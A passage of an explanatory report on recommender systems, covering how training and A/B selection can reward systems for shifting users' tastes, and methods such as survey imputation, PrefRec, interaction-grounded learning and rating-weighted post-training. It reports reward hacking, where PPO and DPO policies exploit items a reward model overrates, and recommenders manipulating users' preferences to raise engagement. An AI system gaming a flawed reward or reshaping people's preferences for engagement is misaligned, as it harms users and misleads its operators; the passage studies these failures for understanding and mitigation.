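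But the drift didn't stop, and even a completely random recommender caused some, because these users always become more interested in whatever they see. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that behaviour not aimed at changing it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences might be fairly stable because they already withstand many competing influences, but add that stability is hard to prove.

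The path-specific objective is also hard to use in practice. Experiments can measure it only for effects that last a single step, so engineers need a simulator or further assumptions about cause and effect. They would also have to observe users' tastes at least partly and decide which parts of a person's mind are off limits. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a similar difficulty with the related idea of rewarding the system according to a separate model of the user's preferences. If a user became interested in politics on her own, an outdated model would keep political articles away from her.

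### What batch training hides and live tests might reveal

Most of the batch systems described earlier count rewards over a day at most, so training doesn't reward them for changing users' tastes over weeks. It still rewards faster effects, such as putting someone in the mood for more of the same. Spotify's long-term score covers the next 60 days, so a podcast that creates a taste for itself can score as well as one that suits a taste the listener already had, because both bring her back.

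Live testing works like population-based training when a company keeps whichever version has the best results, because it compares policies by what each has done to its users. Retraining on the latest log does not by itself make that comparison. The following is an inference from Krueger and colleagues' experiments, which did not involve A/B tests. Suppose version A holds people for 100 minutes a week. Version B starts at 98, but its users watch 1 per cent more each week as their tastes adapt to what it shows. A has the better result in a two-week test. In the eighth week B reaches 105 minutes, so a company that judges by that week keeps B. The selection would favour the model that changed its users even if both models were entirely myopic.

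The pressure to change users is probably weaker in A/B testing than in the simulations. Krueger and colleagues saw the most failures with large populations and frequent selection, but an A/B test typically compares a few versions over days or weeks. Engineers also design those versions, so a strategy as elaborate as Kasirzadeh and Evans's three phases is unlikely to arise by chance. A category that happens to be habit-forming could more easily benefit from the selection.

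A company could imitate context swapping by frequently moving users between versions of its recommender, so that no version benefited from the tastes it had created. This would also remove the credit for good lasting effects, such as most of Spotify's gains from podcasts that people kept listening to.

A lasting rise in a metric also doesn't prove that users have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a temporary intervention had lasting effects because the recommender learned from it. The usual policy had shown some people too little of a category for the system to discover that they liked it. Their responses during the intervention provided that data, and their feeds stayed different afterwards. In a long A/B test, version B's weekly growth could come from the same process and be mistaken for a change in taste.

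### Evidence from toy worlds

All the evidence for these incentives comes from simulations designed to contain them. Krueger and colleagues say that they built their simulated users to change, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) went further and designed rewards to encourage the manipulation of simulated users, but says that the work isn't meant to prove that this happens now or is even possible with current methods. The simulations show that an outer loop or a long horizon can reward a system for changing its users when it is able to, but they can't show how much a recommender could change users on a real platform, or whether doing so would compete with easier ways to raise engagement, such as better predictions.

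No published work, including work from 2025 and 2026, appears to have tested on a live platform whether training or selection favours policies because they change users. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) found in a laboratory study that recommendation cues changed how much people said they liked songs, particularly when they trusted the system, but it did not test whether training rewards such changes. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting, which the earlier simulations don't allow for. If many real users do this, shifting them would take more recommendations and yield less reward.

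The year-long data-diverted test proposed earlier for detecting changed tastes could be adapted to check this. The two groups' systems would differ only in whether the company chose between versions using results from the first few days or results after several months. If the long-term metric rewards changing people, the choices of users in the several-months group should move further towards whatever earns the most engagement.

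## Can the user's own reward be put into the loop?

The safeguards described so far limit what a system gains by changing people, but keep the same logged reward. A platform could instead train the system on a reward closer to the user's own judgement. Several research groups and companies have tried this.

### Predicting the answers nobody gave

Surveys cover only a tiny share of what people watch. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues at Google (2022) address this in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* by training two networks together. An imputation network learns from survey answers to predict how satisfied a user was with any item she consumed, whether or not she was surveyed about it. A policy network learns what to recommend using REINFORCE, the policy-gradient method that Chen and colleagues used at YouTube, with a reward that includes the imputed satisfaction.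 The researchers tested this in live experiments on a large commercial platform and consider the results promising.

One advantage of surveys over clicks is that a platform can choose at random whom to ask and about which item, whereas most clicks and likes come from a small fraction of users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, reports that five of the platforms said they already used surveys about single items.

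Predictions of survey answers are weak, though. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow a bell curve, a video whose prediction is two standard deviations above average will typically get answers only 0.4 standard deviations above average. Ranking by the prediction still helps, but only a fifth as much as ranking by the actual answers would. The surveys may be partly responsible. Workshop participants said it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which is why YouTube once used a scale that ran from "not good" through three kinds of good to "absolutely outstanding".

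Meta's survey model for Facebook Reels is also far from perfect, though it is clearly better than the company's old rules. Of the videos it marks as matching a viewer's interests, 63.2 per cent do match, and it identifies 66.1 per cent of all the videos that match.

The model's output is one more term in the ranking formula. A video with a high predicted match gets what Meta calls "a modest boost", and one with a low predicted match moves down. Meta also uses the predictions as training labels for its retrieval models, so the survey affects which videos reach the final ranking. Meta says every deployed use of the model improved user retention. But the formula keeps its other terms, and the company decides how much weight a predicted survey answer gets relative to predicted watch time.

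A paper or product that claims to optimize "satisfaction" may not use surveys at all. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) defines its reward as a sum of play time, completion, likes, shares and comments, each weighted by how it relates to the time users later spend in the app. YouTube's *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) also aims at "long-term user satisfaction", and its inputs are predictions of short-term behaviour. *Surveys Without Questions* (Sinha, Jain and colleagues, 2020) infers satisfaction ratings from clickstreams without training on any survey data. The inferred ratings predicted purchases better than real survey ratings did, which is useful to a shop but doesn't make them a better measure of satisfaction. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026)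 concludes that most existing approaches still depend on behavioural proxies, strong causal assumptions or offline supervision.

### Who compares the histories?

A survey about one video can't register a change that takes weeks. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *PrefRec*, learn a reward from longer stretches of behaviour. A "teacher" looks at two user histories and says which is better. A neural network then assigns a reward $\hat r$ to every recommendation in both histories, and the model assumes that the teacher prefers history 1 to history 0 with probability

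$$P(1 \succ 0) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^0_t, a^0_t)\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\right)}.$$

If the rewards in one history add up to 3 and those in the other to 1, the teacher should pick the first 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the teacher's choices. The recommender then learns from the fitted rewards by batch reinforcement learning. This is the standard way to train a chatbot from human comparisons. It addresses the difficulty that nobody can say directly how much one video contributed to someone's behaviour over a month.

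The paper's full title refers to "human preferences", and Xue and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers could supply them. In the experiments, however, the teacher is a script. The team took 20,000 pairs of histories from a short-video platform, each 100 recommendation requests long, and the script scored every session in them from 0 to 5:

$$\text{depth level} = \left\lfloor \frac{\text{requests in this session}}{\text{the user's average}} \right\rfloor, \qquad \text{frequency level} = \left\lfloor \frac{\text{the user's average time to return}}{\text{time to return after this session}} \right\rfloor$$

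A user who averages ten requests per session gets a depth level of 2 for a session of 25 requests and 0 for a session of nine. A user who usually returns after 24 hours gets a frequency level of 3 for returning after eight. The script marks the history with the higher total as preferred.

By this standard, more use is always better, so the script would rank the longest sessions highest. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the impulsive user, sessions were longest at the point where the app was worth no more to her than her alternatives.

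On held-out users, PrefRec scored 21 per cent higher than the best rival algorithm on depth, 55 per cent higher on frequency and 30 per cent higher on a mixture. These offline estimates use the same levels that the script used to judge the histories. They are evidence that a learner can recover a long-term engagement score from comparisons alone, but they do not measure whether anyone was happier.

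Human teachers would not necessarily help. A crowdworker would have to guess how a stranger felt from the stranger's activity record, and the paper itself treats rising activity as a sign of satisfaction. The standard would change only if users compared two of their own weeks. The mathematics allows this, and a large platform could probably collect 20,000 such comparisons, although users would have to judge from memory.

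### Inferring what a reaction means

The same action can mean opposite things from different people. One viewer opens the comments under videos she loves, and another opens them only to complain, so any fixed weight on comments is wrong for one of them. In *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2022), Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues try to learn what each user's reactions mean without being told.

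Their method works backwards. Given a user $x$ and her reaction $y$, a model guesses which item $a$ the system had shown her. Suppose the app picks evenly from ten videos, so each has a 10 per cent chance beforehand. The viewer opens the comments only when she loves a video, and the only one she loves is the cello documentary. If she opens the comments, the model can be certain that she saw the documentary. If she scrolls on, each of the other nine videos has a probability of about 11 per cent, so her reaction has revealed almost nothing. The rule is to infer a strong feeling, good or bad, when

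$$P(a \mid y, x) > 2\,P(a \mid x),$$

and indifference otherwise. The factor of 2 comes from assuming that users are indifferent to more than half of what they see. Learning that a user was indifferent this time can then at most double the probability of any item.

The assumption that makes the inference possible is

$$y \perp a \mid x, r,$$

which means that once we know the user and how she feels about an item, her reaction doesn't depend on which item it was. People may differ from one another, but each person has to express pleasure, displeasure and indifference in the same way for all content. The derivation also assumes that each reaction corresponds to exactly one of these feelings. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because earlier theoretical work proved that the problem can't be solved without one.

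A displeased reaction reveals which item the user was shown just as well as a pleased one does, so a version of the method with only two user states, satisfied and not satisfied, treated every strong reaction as a success. The full version adds a third state for dissatisfaction and uses the dislike button to help detect it. Maghakian and colleagues compared both versions with a production system that used a hand-designed reward formula, using data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users.

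| Change from the production system (%) | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | +0.5 | −5.1 | +33.7 |
| Three states | +6.7 | +2.9 | +7.2 |

Only the two-state version's changes in likes and dislikes are statistically significant. With three states, the method did about as well as the hand-designed formula without anyone having to choose the weights.

The method can also learn from unhappy users who never press "dislike". It gives a dislike a reward of $-1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the assumed share of unhappy reactions that are dislikes, and gives every other strong reaction +1. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, one in five unhappy reactions earns −5 and the other four earn +1. The average is −0.2, so the policy learns to avoid such items. In a simulation in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues), users pressed "dislike" for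 20 per cent of the items that displeased them and skipped the rest of those items, and the method learned that a skip meant displeasure.

The main assumption is doubtful in a real feed. Someone who argues under political posts may watch documentaries without commenting, and Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that reactions can depend on content as well as on feelings. They also had no measure of how satisfied the image app's users really were, so they judged success by clicks, likes and dislikes.

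The hidden reward is also not quite the user's own reward. If she finds one kind of video hard to resist, that video can be inferred from her reaction, and the method treats it as satisfying unless she presses "dislike". If she wakes up the next morning regretting how she spent the evening, the log does not record her regret.

### Star ratings for a generative recommender

Generative recommenders first learn to imitate the log, including accidental clicks. Post-training then adjusts them towards some reward, as with chatbots. *Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders* (Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) lists watch time, completion, repeat engagement, ratings and reviews as possible rewards. Its experiments on public data use the number of stars a user gave a film or book. A rating is a deliberate judgement, so it should be closer to the user's own reward than a click.

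The researchers compared two ways of using the ratings. The first trains a reward model to predict ratings, then optimizes the recommender against it with PPO or DPO, two standard methods for fine-tuning chatbots. The second repeats the imitation training without a reward model, but weights each logged row by its rating, either linearly or exponentially. The table shows the change in nDCG, relative to plain imitation, on items that users had rated 4.5 stars or more.

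| Dataset | PPO (%) | DPO (%) | Linear weights (%) | Exponential weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | −77 | −93 | +10 | +12 |
| MovieLens 20M | −34 | −89 | +5 | +9 |
| Amazon Books | −71 | −98 | +6 | +9 |

PPO and DPO failed because the reward model was poor. On MovieLens 1M and Amazon Books, it predicted ratings less accurately than the item's average rating did. Yet on every dataset, including a private one from Netflix, either PPO or DPO got the highest score from the reward model. The policies had apparently found items that the model overrated.

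The test may exaggerate the collapse. It scores a policy on whether it ranks an item from the user's log near the top, so a good recommendation the user never came across counts as a miss. But a policy that has learned what people like should still find many of the items they are known to love, and DPO removed nearly all of that ability.

Exponential weighting gives a row with reward $r$ the weight $e^{r/\lambda}$. The resulting policy is

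$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\lambda},$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the logging policy. With $\lambda = 1$, a five-star row counts 7.4 times as much as a three-star row, compared with 1.7 times under linear weighting. Adding a constant to all ratings changes nothing, so this rule doesn't have the linear rule's dependence on where the scale starts. A small $\lambda$ follows the ratings aggressively, noise included, and a large one stays close to the log. The best values were between about 0.5 and 1.

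Chidambaram and colleagues call the method immune to reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward. It is immune to flaws in a learned reward model, because it doesn't use one, but not to flaws in the logged reward. Their guarantee assumes that errors in the logged rewards average out to zero. Errors caused by a viewer's mood might do so, but those caused by clickbait don't, because clickbait raises the logged reward of the same items every time.

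The guarantee is also weak. With probability $1-\delta$, the new policy's value falls short of the old one's by at most $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of items. With noise of half a star, the 3,706 films of MovieLens 1M and $\delta = 0.05$, this allows a loss of 4.9 stars, more than the whole scale, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

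### Short-run losses and long-run retention

Companies have more experience with non-engagement signals than they have published. Cunningham and colleagues collected what the workshop's participants were willing to share, along with leaked documents and public statements. In several cases, engagement fell at first and recovered later.

When YouTube began to rank sensational, tabloid-like videos lower, people at first watched slightly less (0.5 per cent less in the third week), but by the third month they were watching more than a comparison group. Facebook ran roughly the reverse experiment, giving a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms, such as those that penalize clickbait. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active overall.

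Tests before a launch typically run for one or two weeks. If YouTube had judged its change by watch time in such a test, it would probably have dropped the change, and Facebook would have concluded that its quality terms were reducing engagement. An outer loop with short tests therefore tends to remove these signals, even at a company that cares only about retention.

Quality scores come from paid raters, classifiers or fixed rules, so they are not the user's own judgements. User surveys come closer. Multiple platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was associated with long-term retention, though other survey models were not. In 2024 the authors knew of no clear public evidence of such a link. Meta's report on Reels now provides some, although Meta is reporting on its own product.

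The platform can also partly control the result through the wording of the survey. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers agreed with its other measures of misinformation.

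Broader measures rarely show whether a ranking change helped. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major ranking change meant to promote "meaningful social interaction". It found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and a group that had gone without it for six months. Platforms said that most ranking changes have effects too small to detect reliably, even on satisfaction with the product. A company may therefore be able to show people more posts that they call worthwhile without knowing whether they are better off.

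### Users who train their own feed

Users can also try to correct the feed themselves, but apart from following accounts, at most a few per cent use the controls that platforms offer. Much depends on the default. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when doing so was optional, but 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold by making its controls easier to reach.

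Rare signals can still be useful if a model generalizes from them. In a Facebook analysis from 2022, negative reactions were about 0.5 per cent as common as positive ones. A model that predicted dislikes from signals such as the X in the corner of a post still raised "worth your time" survey results by 3.3 per cent and reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8 to 10 per cent. But people also report or hide posts to lower the posts' ranking for everyone else.

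A user can influence a recommender without changing any settings by declining what it recommends. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* analyzes when doing so is worthwhile for the user. In one of its examples, a woman wants calm music while she works, but she is also a fan of a singer who distracts her and keeps her listening longer. She chooses deliberately whether to engage with a recommendation, and impulse then determines how long she listens. The algorithm maximizes engagement, so it recommends the singer unless it can infer that she is a user who would decline.

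Let $r_a$ be the value to her of the tempting item and $r_b$ the larger value of the one she really wants, and let $\gamma$ be her own discount factor. Suppose too few people share her wishes for the algorithm to offer calm music by default. If she accepts the singer every time, she gets $r_a/(1-\gamma)$ in total. If she refuses once, she gets nothing at that step, but the algorithm learns what she wants and she gets $r_b$ at every later step, which is worth $\gamma r_b/(1-\gamma)$. Refusing is better when $\gamma > r_a/r_b$. The paper expresses this as a critical horizon, the number of recommendations she has to look ahead:

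$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

If a user looks further ahead than this, she trains the algorithm and her total loss is fixed. Otherwise, she accepts whatever tempts her, and her loss grows with every recommendation.

A button that lets her show disinterest shortens the horizon, even if pressing it costs her a little effort $c$. She can then signal what she wants and still enjoy the tempting item some of the time. If impulse keeps her $\ell$ times as long with the item she wants as with the tempting one, where $\ell$ is less than 1, the critical horizon becomes

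$$\frac{r_b - (\ell\, r_a - c)}{r_b - r_a}.$$

The table uses $r_b = 10$, $\ell = 0.5$ and $c = 1$.

| Value of the tempting item | Critical horizon without a button | Critical horizon with a button |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 9.5 | 20 | 12.5 |

The burden is greatest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one. Each choice then matters little, so only a patient user will bother to pass up the tempting item. She may have to look five recommendations ahead every time she opens the app, because in this model what she wants can change between sessions.

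The user's task is easier in the model than in practice, because the model assumes that she knows what each item is worth to her and that the algorithm starts with an accurate account of how every type of user behaves. A real system must also record her refusals before it can learn from them. Chen and colleagues' YouTube learner left unclicked videos out of its record of the user, so it would have learned nothing about her from a video she refused.

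### Would retraining exploit these rewards too?

A common objection is that each of these methods supplies another proxy, which repeated training will exploit as it exploited clicks. The methods do all supply proxies, and two of the experiments show exploitation directly. DPO favored items that a reward model overrated, and the two-state version of interaction-grounded learning made recommendations that drew dislikes.

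But an imperfect proxy can still help. As in the example of the three videos, training on any reward helps users as long as the items that score higher on it tend to be better for them. A survey prediction with a correlation of only 0.2 could meet that condition where clicks don't. Over many rounds, the effect depends on which kind of error the proxy contains.

Under the exponential rule, if a company samples from each new policy and retrains on its log, each round multiplies a video's probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, so $n$ rounds have the same effect as one round with $\lambda/n$. Random errors that are fresh in each round partly cancel, but constant errors add up. If the reward overstates one of two equally good videos by 0.1 stars every time, then with $\lambda = 1$ the odds between them reach 20 to 1 after 30 retrainings.

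A constant error in a survey model need not persist, because the platform can keep surveying users. Suppose the model predicts that 60 per cent of viewers will call a certain kind of video worth their time, when the true figure is 30 per cent, and the policy therefore shows these videos ten million times a day. If one showing in 10,000 produces a survey answer, the platform gets 1,000 new answers a day, enough to estimate the true figure to within about three percentage points. Evidence of the error therefore builds up faster as the policy exploits it more. This argument rests on arithmetic, not a published result, and it works only for errors that affect many people. If the model is wrong about how a few thousand viewers will rate a video, the platform might never get enough answers to correct it.

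Click training has no such check, since its log contains only clicks. Chidambaram and colleagues' PPO and DPO policies had none either, because they were trained on a fixed dataset and nobody rated their new recommendations.

Collecting more survey answers doesn't help if the question measures the wrong thing. Someone can want every video and still regret the length of the session, and a model trained on answers about single videos would keep her watching. A platform could check for this problem by training on one question and testing with another, such as whether yesterday's session was time well spent. If scores on the training question rose while scores on the test question fell, training would be exploiting the survey. Meta's rise in high survey ratings doesn't test this, because the company used the same question it had trained on.

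The operator's goal is a further limit. Companies choose which survey terms to keep and how to weight them, and the workshop's participants mostly discussed their value for retention. If a company keeps only the terms that bring people back, users' judgements affect the feed only where they agree with that goal. A viewer who thinks she would be better off using the app less could then say so in every survey without changing what the app shows her.
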